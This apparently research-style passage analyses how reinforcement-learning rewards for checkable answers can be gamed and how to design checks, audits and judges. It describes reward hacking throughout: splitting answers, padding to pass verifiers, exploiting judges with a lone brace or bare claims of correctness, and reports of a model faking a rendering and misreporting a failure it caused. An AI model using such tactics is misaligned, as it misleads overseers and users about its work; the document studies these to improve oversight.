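Splitting an answer can multiply the reward. If a long answer has five claims and the policy sends each as a separate answer that takes two minutes to check, each earns 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 at the lower charge. Together they earn 4.65, while the single answer earned 0.85. Scoring the user's whole question once removes this gain, as long as the charge also covers follow-up messages. He and colleagues looked for splitting at the company that counted pull requests and found none, since the median size of a change rose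 from 35 lines to 61. But those developers had to answer to colleagues, so this is only weak evidence that a policy in training wouldn't split its answers.

The unit used to measure effort also matters. Penalising answers per page opened favours citing one enormous document, while penalising them per token read favours dense shorthand. Minutes spent checking are harder to game in these ways, but they depend on the rater, so a good answer would be penalised if its rater read slowly. A fair comparison between drafts therefore requires using the same rater for all of them or assigning raters at random.

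### Charging effort only at a fixed accuracy

The usual remedy is to count checking effort only when the verdicts are accurate enough. This is needed partly because group normalisation cancels the size of the penalty when drafts differ only in checking time. If a rater reaches the right verdict on all four drafts in a group, training favours the draft that was quickest to check, whether the penalty per minute is 0.001 or 0.1, which is what the designer wants. But the same happens when all four verdicts are wrong, and training then reinforces the draft that misled the rater fastest.

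Giving every wrong verdict 0, with no deduction for effort, removes that pressure but doesn't stop the policy from trading accuracy for speed. With a deduction of 0.02 per minute for right verdicts, a right verdict earns 0.80 on the long answer and 0.96 on the short one. Multiplying each reward by the accuracy of verdicts on that answer gives 0.76 and 0.82, so the short answer still has the higher expected reward.

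An accuracy floor is stricter. Let *s* be the share of correct verdicts, *s*\* the required share, *t* the checking time, *T* the time limit and *b* a bonus for speed:

reward = *s*, if *s* is below *s*\*

reward = *s* + *b* × (1 − *t* / *T*), if *s* is at least *s*\*

With a floor of 95%, a limit of 10 minutes and a bonus of 0.2, the reward is 0.95 for the long answer and 0.85 for the short one. If the long answer quotes the decisive sentences, checking it takes only 4 minutes at the same accuracy, and the reward rises to 1.07.

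The floor has to apply separately to completeness and soundness, since a rater who accepts everything from a policy that is right 95% of the time would meet a 95% floor on overall accuracy. The test set therefore needs deliberately wrong answers, including some written to look simple.

Each verdict is only right or wrong, so measuring accuracy takes many of them. Distinguishing 95% accuracy from 85% with reasonable confidence takes about 140 verdicts on each kind of answer. At ten minutes per verdict, the long answer alone would take 23 hours. A developer could instead measure accuracy across a large batch, but a misleading answer could then go unnoticed among good ones.

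*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) shows that the effort needed to check answers can be measured at a fixed error rate, at least for document work in financial services. It measures the share of a tool's output that a reviewer must inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%. Reviewers had to inspect all the output of a tool that didn't state its confidence, but only 49% of the output of one that cited its sources and stated its confidence. With the second tool, errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. The threshold for skipping review was set on half the cases and tested on the other half, so the 49% figure doesn't rely on hindsight. The study was an evaluation and did not train a model on the result.

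Conditions of this kind don't prevent all gaming. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a bonus for responses that were likely under a reference model, given only when a verifier confirmed that the response had followed its instructions. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text that passed the verifier, which didn't check substance. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. An accuracy floor would leave a similar gap, because a rater can quickly and correctly confirm an answer that is of little use.

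## Whether rewarding checkability favours easy but less useful content

Rewarding an answer for what a checker can confirm may push the policy towards claims that are easy to confirm. Much of an answer's value can lie in content that is harder to check, such as a judgement about which risk matters more, a synthesis of studies that disagree, or an inference that no source has drawn. In the ibuprofen example, a source can confirm that the drug raises blood pressure. But the patient mainly wants to know whether a few days of pain relief justify the risk to the kidneys, and no single passage answers that. A policy that gave six well-cited facts and no advice could score higher than one that gave three facts and a careful recommendation.

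A gap in the scoring makes training favour easy but less useful content only if the useful content competes with the checkable content, for example for space in the answer. If training that improves one also improves the other, rewarding the checkable content helps both.

### The multitask argument

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Because the tests measure basic skills, critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, and they preferred a fixed salary.

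Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), and tests measure only task 1. The best bonus per unit of test score is

*b* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂) / (1 + risk term)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ measure how much the school gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder extra work on one task makes the other, and *C*₂₂ measures how quickly task 2 gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The risk term is zero if the test scores are exact and grows as they get noisier.

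Suppose *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ are all 1 and the test measures basic skills exactly. If the tasks don't affect each other, *C*₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 1. If they compete, the best bonus falls to 0.5 when *C*₁₂ is 0.5 and to zero when *C*₁₂ is 1, even though the test is exact. If they help each other, with *C*₁₂ at −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5. The best bonus for one task therefore depends on how that task interacts with work that nobody measures.

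A fixed salary works in this model only because teachers do some of both tasks without a bonus. The nearest equivalent in AI training is the policy's ability before reinforcement learning. A policy that can already weigh evidence fairly well may keep doing so if training does not discourage it, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy helps preserve the skill.

### Applying the argument to AI training

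Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the argument over to AI. In their model, an answer has several qualities, the scoring covers only some of them, and the policy has a fixed budget of effort. The policy behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

scored quality: λ × *r* + (1 − λ) × *w*

unscored quality: (1 − λ) × *w*

Here *w* is the quality's true value, *r* is its weight in the reward, and λ is how much the reward, rather than the true value, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that unscored qualities never get more effort than the best allocation would give them, and usually get less.

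Suppose an answer has two qualities, supported citations (scored) and sound weighing of the evidence (unscored). Both have a true value of 1, *r* is 1, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is then half and half.

| λ | Effort on citations | Effort on weighing the evidence | Value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61% | 39% | 99% |
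| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 77% |

The loss is small until the reward dominates. This example contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever *r* is below *w*. When λ and *r* are both 0.5, citations still get 69% of the effort, because the unscored quality has lost even more weight.

They expect the problem to grow when models use tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair needs checking, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 create at least 210.

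To the objection that a scorer could judge the whole answer at once, Wang and Huang reply that a single number compresses all the qualities into one signal. This doesn't answer the objection, because a single number that rose with every quality in proportion to its value would give exactly the right incentive. The difficulty is that a hurried or weak scorer can't detect some of the qualities. Wang and Huang accept that unscored qualities suffer less when the same effort improves scored ones. They also accept that their result doesn't apply where checks cover everything that matters, which they consider possible in formal verification. The paper contains no experiments, so evidence for the effect has to come from elsewhere.

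### Leaving out hard claims

A policy that loses reward for errors can protect its score by writing less. The retrieval-checked policy did this when it shortened its biographies, though they lost few correct claims.

When training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, models leave fewer questions unanswered. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared models on factual questions before and after training to reason. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered before the training and 103 after it. On questions both versions attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. But a version trained only to imitate another model's reasoning, without reinforcement learning, left 102 unanswered, so verifiable rewards weren't the only cause. In a larger pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1,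 unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81, while accuracy on questions both attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. Omission therefore depends more on the penalties a designer sets than on checkable rewards as such.

Developers also leave out material that is hard to check when they choose what to train and test on. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Russian-language model that the company T-Tech built for more than 200 internal applications. To train it to follow instructions, the developers generated 72,000 distinct constraints on answers, such as a required format, and kept the 43,000 for which they could produce reliable checking programs. They also dropped about 28% of the requests sampled for their test of tool use, either because annotators couldn't agree on acceptable answers or because the answer was free text that the scoring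 program couldn't judge.

For the search test, annotators kept only questions that a single page of the company's wiki could answer. Exclusions like this make the scores more reliable, and some of the discarded constraints were badly specified. But a model could do very well on the search test without combining two sources.

### Copying instead of synthesis

Copying a source's words is the safest way to make a claim that the source supports. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) provide the best-known evidence that this can make answers less useful. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, they put 1,450 questions to each of four early AI search engines, and 34 annotators judged the answers. In the table, precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and recall is the share of statements that the citations fully support. The last column shows how similar an engine's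 statements are to the source sentences behind them, with 100 meaning identical wording.

| Engine | Precision | Recall | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. They suggest that engines got high precision by copying text that often failed to answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied well-supported but irrelevant statements about biological evolution from its sources.

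The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on four engines whose usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points, and the annotators rated usefulness before they checked any citations. YouChat had the highest rating although its citations supported only one statement in nine. The ratings probably partly reflect apparent support, so the study can't show how much real usefulness is lost when an engine becomes more precise.

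The four engines are also long out of date, and later results suggest that precision and usefulness can improve together. DR Tulu's citations improved during reinforcement learning. A citation reward alone would still favour copying, but the rubrics that scored DR Tulu's content probably kept it from copying at the expense of answering the question. Agents trained on connected chains of evidence also did better on open-ended reports than agents trained on final answers alone.

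Answers are still hardest to support when the question has no ready-made answer. In the 2023 study, recall averaged 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam and 58.5% on search queries that Wikipedia passages could answer. A policy rewarded for supported statements would therefore receive less reward for attempting the essay questions than for answering the search queries.

### Formal compliance with poor quality

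An answer can also meet every scored condition and still be useless. When Tsymboi and colleagues first trained their model on constraint-checking programs, its reward rose while its answers became much shorter. In one example, the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans do, and the first letters of the answer's lines had to spell "EXAMPLE". The model wrote the seven letters, one per line, and never gave the answer, which is 50.

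The fix adds a quality threshold. Let *V* be the reward from the checking programs, *S* the score that a reward model gives the answer, and *S*₀ the average score of eight answers that a larger model wrote to the same request:

reward = *V* + 1, if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above *S*₀

reward = *V* − 0.5, if *V* is above 0 and *S* is at or below *S*₀

reward = *V*, if *V* is 0 or less

If *V* is 1, a good answer earns 2 and the bare acrostic earns 0.5. This worked better than a length penalty. But the quality term depends on a reward model trained on preferences, so it brings back some of the weakness that programs were meant to avoid.

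T-Tech trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward. The copy trained on constraints used the repaired reward.

| Reward | Constraint test | Tool-use test (English) | Quality on company requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Meeting constraints | 82.7 | 68.2 | 64.3 |
| Correct tool calls | 78.4 | 72.3 | 62.7 |
| General quality, from a reward model | 77.3 | 68.5 | 70.7 |

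Each reward mainly improved the skill it measured. Quality on company requests fell by 1.7 points in the constraint run and by 3.3 in the tool-call run, which fits the multitask argument. The first drop is small enough to be partly noise, and the model from that run improved on a public set of difficult Russian requests.

The tool-call run also shows when it is relatively safe to leave a quality unscored. When the right response was plain text, any text without a tool call earned full reward, whether or not it was helpful, yet the replies did not become empty. Tsymboi and colleagues explain that minimal replies had no advantage under this reward, whereas they had been an easy way to pass the constraint programs.

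### The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Something can be completely checkable and still hard to understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

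By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a second, separately written checker over the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The programs couldn't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so the communities relied on a definition that experts had already vetted.

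Alpöge released no human-readable paper, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, is still a draft and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so readers can be sure that the theorem is true long before they understand why.

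The proof is evidence against one version of the worry, because it shows that content that is easy to check can still be hard to produce. Mathematicians had tried to prove this statement for more than 160 years. But even a perfect check can miss much of what makes a proof useful, since mathematicians want ideas they can use on other problems and acceptance by Lean doesn't measure that. Brevity also has to be valued separately, because a reward for accepted proofs would give the same score to the 17-million-line version as to the 76,000-line version posted five days later, which Rubinstein also checked.

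### Whether checkable tasks build general ability

Supporters of checkable rewards argue that training on mathematics and code builds skills that carry over to other work. If so, the tasks are complements, like the teacher's tasks when *C*₁₂ is negative, and strong rewards for the checkable ones are justified.

Tu and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether training with checkable rewards extends what a model can do. In one study, long training with a controlled drift penalty and periodic resets let a model reach solutions that repeated sampling from the starting model hadn't found, especially on problems where the starting model was weak. Other studies found that the trained model's advantage shrinks when the starting model gets the same number of attempts, which suggests that training mostly made the model better at picking answers it could already produce. A comparison across fields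 found broad benefits in mathematics, code and science, while performance in logic, simulation and work with tables improved when the training used tasks from those fields. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method works where answers are checkable but that claims of better general reasoning are still provisional.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) offers a possible explanation, proposing that AI's abilities are uneven because training lacks a signal for mental functions that are hard to infer from behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking.

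A widening gap between checkable and open-ended work doesn't show that checkable rewards harm open-ended work. Both could be improving, with checkable work improving faster, and reviewers may be harder to satisfy than tests. The multitask argument predicts only that open-ended skills fall short of what the same training effort could have achieved. What Kapoor and colleagues describe fits that prediction, but it could also happen just because open-ended research is harder to learn.

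T-Tech's results show little transfer between rewards, but they come from a single 32-billion-parameter model trained on narrow tasks, and frontier developers train on a much wider range. On this evidence, training on checkable tasks seems to improve ability well beyond the exact tasks in the training set, but much less reliably in work unlike anything that is scored. A developer who wants good judgement probably has to reward it directly.

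### Scoring coverage, importance and uncertainty

The simplest way to guard against omission is to score coverage, the share of the necessary content that an answer contains. T-Tech's search test does this with a list of claims from a model answer, which annotators reviewed and corrected. Recall *R* is the share of those claims that appear in the answer, and the grounded rate *G* is the share of the answer's claims that have a supporting citation. The score combines *R* and *G* with the F1 formula from DR Tulu's citation reward.

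An answer that makes two of ten expected claims, both well cited, has *R* = 0.2 and *G* = 1 and scores 0.33. A fuller answer with both values at 0.8 scores 0.8, so saying little no longer earns a high score. But copying out the whole source page with citations would score 1, because the formula doesn't penalise claims that are irrelevant to the question, so the formula also needs a measure of relevance. T-Tech used the score only to evaluate models, so we don't know how a policy trained on the score would exploit it.

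Coverage lists can capture most of what people value. Tsymboi and colleagues gave annotators a checklist for each request, with objective items based on the fixed wording of the company's prompt and subjective items based on the details of each case. They then used each annotator group's checklist answers to reconstruct its overall preference. Agreement between the reconstructed and actual preferences, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for generated content and 0.85 for summaries. With the objective items alone, it fell to 0.49 and 0.72.

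Automating the checklist is harder, particularly for summaries, which are the closest of these tasks to synthesis. A model that graded summaries item by item agreed with people less (0.53) than one that picked the better summary (0.61). Agreement was highest (0.68) when the model saw the checklist but gave a single overall verdict. For generated content, grading each item and then giving an overall verdict worked best (0.79). Splitting an answer into checkable points may therefore lose some of what makes it good as a whole.

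A list that weights every item equally still favours easy facts. Suppose an answer has room for either two more facts, each 95% likely to be right, or a judgement on short courses of ibuprofen that is 70% likely to be right. A right claim adds its weight to the score, and a wrong one subtracts *k* times its weight. In the last row, the score is instead a rescaled Brier score for a stated confidence *c*, 1 − 4 × (*Y* − *c*)², multiplied by the weight.

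| Scoring | Two easy facts, weight 1 each | Judgement, weight 1 | Judgement, weight 5 | Judgement, weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 4.80 |
| *k* = 9 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −10.00 | −24.00 |
| Stated confidence | 1.62 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.92 |

If the penalty is mild, a weight of 5 is enough to make the judgement worth including, but if it is severe, extra weight makes including the judgement even less worthwhile, because the weight multiplies the penalty as well as the reward. Giving the most important question the highest weight can therefore give the policy the strongest incentive to avoid it.

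Rewarding disclosed uncertainty removes this problem. An honest confidence never earns less than 0 on average, so a large enough weight makes it worth including the judgement unless the policy is exactly 50% sure. The patient would then read that a short course is probably safe, with 70% confidence, instead of two more facts about blood pressure.

Weighting still works only if somebody can determine whether the judgement was right. If the checker can do so for only half of such judgements and gives the rest 0, the weight has to double to compensate.

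Another remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. T-Tech did something similar by training its three copies separately and then merging their parameters into one model. The merged model scored 79.9 on constraints, 66.0 on tool use in Russian and 69.6 for quality on company requests. A model trained on all three rewards at once from the same starting point scored 77.0, 60.9 and 70.3. Joint training did worse on the checkable skills and slightly better on general quality, so competition between rewards doesn't always favour whatever is easiest to check.

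## Who carries out the deep checks

To get a trusted verdict on an answer, a developer can ask an expert, use a stronger model with search and other tools, or look at what happens after a user acts on the answer.

| Source of the verdict | Accuracy | Cost | Delay | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Highest, though experts split on hard cases | Up to an hour of skilled work per answer | Hours to days | Hide the fault where the expert won't look |
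| Stronger model | About 90% on ordinary items, 70% on hard ones | Cents per answer, more with search | Seconds to minutes | Find wording that the model wrongly accepts |
| Later outcome | Direct, but one case says little | Following up users | Days to years | Steer users away from actions with visible results |

### What experts add

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) tests whether a model can stand in for doctors in checking medical citations. Its system, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to split a medical answer into separate statements and mark each as found or not found in the cited page. GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Across five leading models, between about half and 90% of answers included at least one statement that their sources didn't support. For GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

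Even with that level of agreement, the doctors are still needed, because they can judge more than support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on the study's design, its age and who took part. Answer A's kidney trial isn't adequate for a patient taking lisinopril, and a pharmacist's knowledge matters most for judgments like this.

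Careful human checking takes a lot of time. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (*OSReward*, 2026) collected 1,019 records of AI agents trying to complete tasks on a computer. Three annotators independently read each record in full and decided whether the agent had succeeded. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the record together and settled it. The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per record. The reviewers also discarded records with quality problems, so the remaining ones are probably easier to judge than a random sample.

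Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked how well six models did 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the criteria that Epoch uses for its employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

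One of these models, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A spot check would have confirmed that the 22% figure matched the data, but a grader had to understand the experiment to see that the token limit had caused the failures.

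The November round compared newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark-based index. The gap comes from a small set of tasks judged by one organisation's standards, so it may not hold for other kinds of work.

Experts can still miss faults in parts of the work that they don't open. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects and has people compare every result with a paid professional's. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, a finished picture of a 3D design. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that catching this required opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.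 An expert who judged only the picture would have been checking apparent support.

### What a stronger model gets right, and for how much

Sun and colleagues used their human annotators' verdicts to test 27 models as judges. Each judge read the agent's written reasoning and actions along with the last five screenshots, and had no tools. The annotators had disagreed on most of the 284 records in the hard subset, and 70% of the 284 are failures.

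| Judge | Accuracy, all records | Accuracy, hard records | Cost of judging all 1,019 records once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | about $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | $45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | under $3 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B, trained for judging | 85.6% | 62.7% | 30 to 60 times less than the leading judges |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 70% on the hard records, catching 69.7% of the failures and accepting 69.8% of the successes. A judge that rejected everything would get about the same score but accept none of the successes. By the break-even formula for audits, with a gain of 0.2 and a 5% audit rate, the penalty would have to be 5.0 at Claude's rates for all records and 10.1 at its rates for hard ones. A penalty based on its average accuracy would therefore be too small for the hard tasks.

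Newer models may well judge better, but the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. In about two thirds of the errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing the judge a different selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than running the same judge twice. A policy trained against such a judge could increase its reward by ending every attempt with a confident claim of success.

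More thinking time helped weak judges but hardly helped the strongest. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but a vote can't reveal which one.

Search makes each verdict more expensive. *Features as Rewards* describes an alternative that cost $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether Gemini would accept a correction to a false claim. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its score by changing its own internal state.

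The resulting system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 points of that came from the policy becoming more truthful. The rest came from finding and correcting claims while the model was answering. The probes detected 56% to 61% of false claims. The approach still needs expensive verdicts, because Gemini had to label the probes' training data. Gemini also judged the final result, so any mistake it makes consistently would be hard to see, although the researchers checked samples by hand. They suggest using the probes for most answers and running the full check when the probes' results are uncertain.

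### When a cheap, error-prone judge is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using different judges to score the answers against lists of criteria. Three leading models then graded the trained models. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B. Models trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge for each test. Choosing the lowest-cost judge with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, and 6.2 points on one medical test.

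Judges that agreed more often with the leading models didn't always produce better policies. On the medical test, gpt-oss 20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. A very weak judge, with an F1 score of 0.54, left the smallest policy well below its starting level. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen policy whose judge was an untrained copy of itself also ended below its starting level, although that judge's F1 score was about 0.76.

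Training can tolerate a judge's errors if they don't depend on how answers are worded. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever their wording. A right answer then earns 0.6 more on average than a wrong one, so training still favours right answers, though with more noise. An earlier study by members of the same team found that random errors in up to 20% of verdicts on code lowered performance by about one point. Errors are more dangerous when they depend on wording. If the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers written in a certain style, those answers earn more on average than right ones.

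Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured when this happens. Some judges of mathematics answers accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers using the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them claim to be correct without showing any working and the judge accepts 60% of those, it rewards about 3.1 such answers per step. If 0.5% consist of a single brace and the judge accepts 90% of those, it rewards about 1.2. The policy should therefore learn to make unsupported claims before it learns to answer with a brace, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the braces.

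This prediction held in all 12 of the main runs in which the policy exploited its judge. The first pattern exploited was the one with the highest false-acceptance rate in only six of those runs. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, and policies exploited that judge in all three runs on hard problems. Another judge was 93.3% accurate but accepted the brace on only 13% of problems, and a policy exploited that judge in one run of three.

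Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers, so an accepted trick got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Blocking a pattern by rule gave little protection. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over in two earlier runs, a different one took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had.

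The two studies are consistent once exposure is taken into account. Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to the policy's earlier training because the original policy produced one in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few to matter. Plesner's policies had no such training, and the experiments didn't test for exploitable weaknesses. A cheap judge is therefore probably good enough when its mistakes are scattered, the policy rarely writes what it wrongly accepts, and many of the answers are right. It is risky on hard tasks, in long runs, and with policies that already have bad habits. Policies often produce unsupported citations before reinforcement learning, so exposure to this problem may be high from the start.

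A developer can estimate exposure before training. Lyu and colleagues did so with 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what one of their runs produced. The estimate only covers patterns that somebody thought to look for, so deep audits have to find the others.

### Who checks the stronger model

When a stronger model audits the policy, something else has to establish that the auditor's verdicts are right. A still stronger model could do this, but its verdicts would need checking too. Developers will also want to train the strongest model available, and they will have no stronger model to audit it.

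A judge no stronger than the system it grades can reduce the number of trusted labels needed to evaluate that system by at most half, according to a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that Plesner and colleagues cite. Such a judge also tends to share the system's blind spots. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Wang and colleagues found that policies scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher when the reward model came from the same model family.

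Agreement between judges isn't reliable evidence that they are right. Sun and colleagues built the training data for OS-Shepherd by keeping only the records on which varied strong judges nearly all agreed. This removes many random errors, but not errors that all the judges make. Sending experts only the cases on which judges disagree misses these shared errors too, so experts also need to check a random sample of the cases on which the judges agreed.

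The final checker doesn't have to be more capable than the model it checks. A program can run code or measure a 3D model, and a debating opponent can point a weaker checker to the decisive evidence. Where neither works, people can estimate the strongest model's error rate by checking a sample of its verdicts, even if they couldn't do all of its work themselves. The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. In Plesner's study, two human reviewers examined 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. Even a larger sample won't reveal faults that experts can't recognise after a deep audit.

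### Learning from what happens later

An outcome can expose a fault that every checker missed. If a patient follows the advice about ibuprofen and a blood test later shows kidney damage, the answer's fluent wording has no effect on the test. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary feedback lacks this protection. A user who rates an assistant straight after a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. They compare two estimates of an answer's value:

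foresight value = average benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average benefit, given a model of the world that the conversation has not influenced

Training on ratings given before the outcome is known rewards an assistant for making users optimistic. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the user's decision and its result, and show the rater the result before asking for feedback. This avoids exposing people to real harm and doesn't require waiting for real results.

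The main test of the method used a shopping assistant that could see the price and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. A customer who bought something unsuitable scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scored 0.8. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customers, the results and the feedback. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

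In the final test, 200 people shopped with one of two eight-billion-parameter assistants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given right after the conversation hardly differed, so a developer relying on them would have missed the harm. The habit also carried over somewhat to tests for hallucination, where the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

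The shop was a favourable case because every product had a list of true features and checking a purchase was simple. A simulator can remove the assistant's influence over the rater's guess, but it can't supply missing knowledge. If it lacks the information that ibuprofen and lisinopril together can strain the kidneys, it will report that the patient is well. For such questions, simulated hindsight is another verdict from a model and needs the same checking. Liang and colleagues also accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

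Real outcomes avoid that problem but bring others, the first of which is delay. A policy can change thousands of times before a patient's next blood test. The developer has to either store the answers and use the results in a later run, or train a model to predict the outcomes, and a policy could learn to exploit that model.

Noise is often a worse problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of patients have kidney trouble after advice from one version of an assistant and 1% after advice from a better one. One patient staying well is almost no evidence of which version gave the advice. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 770 patients per version.

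Credit is also hard to assign. The patient may have ignored the advice, taken a higher dose or already had kidney disease, and a bad result doesn't show which of the answer's five claims was wrong. Outcomes are missing for people who don't act. In the shopping study, customers who bought nothing received no further information. A policy scored only on reported harm could do well by discouraging every decision, just as one punished for errors can learn to abstain.

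### A worked audit budget

A developer can use the sources for different jobs, since each is weak where another is strong. Suppose a health assistant trains for 300 steps with 32,768 answers per step, the scale behind the $344,064 estimate. Gemma scores every answer at Plesner's price. A stronger model audits a random 5% at the price of Claude Opus 4.6, plus five searches per answer at $35 per thousand searches. In ten rounds, pharmacists check 400 of the audited answers, and a second pharmacist repeats 40 of those checks to measure how often experts agree. This example assumes $50 for each half-hour check and $20 for each patient follow-up.

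| Check | Number of answers | Cost of each | Total cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.8 million | $0.00045 | $4,400 | Seconds |
| Stronger model with search | 491,520 | $0.31 | $151,500 | Minutes |
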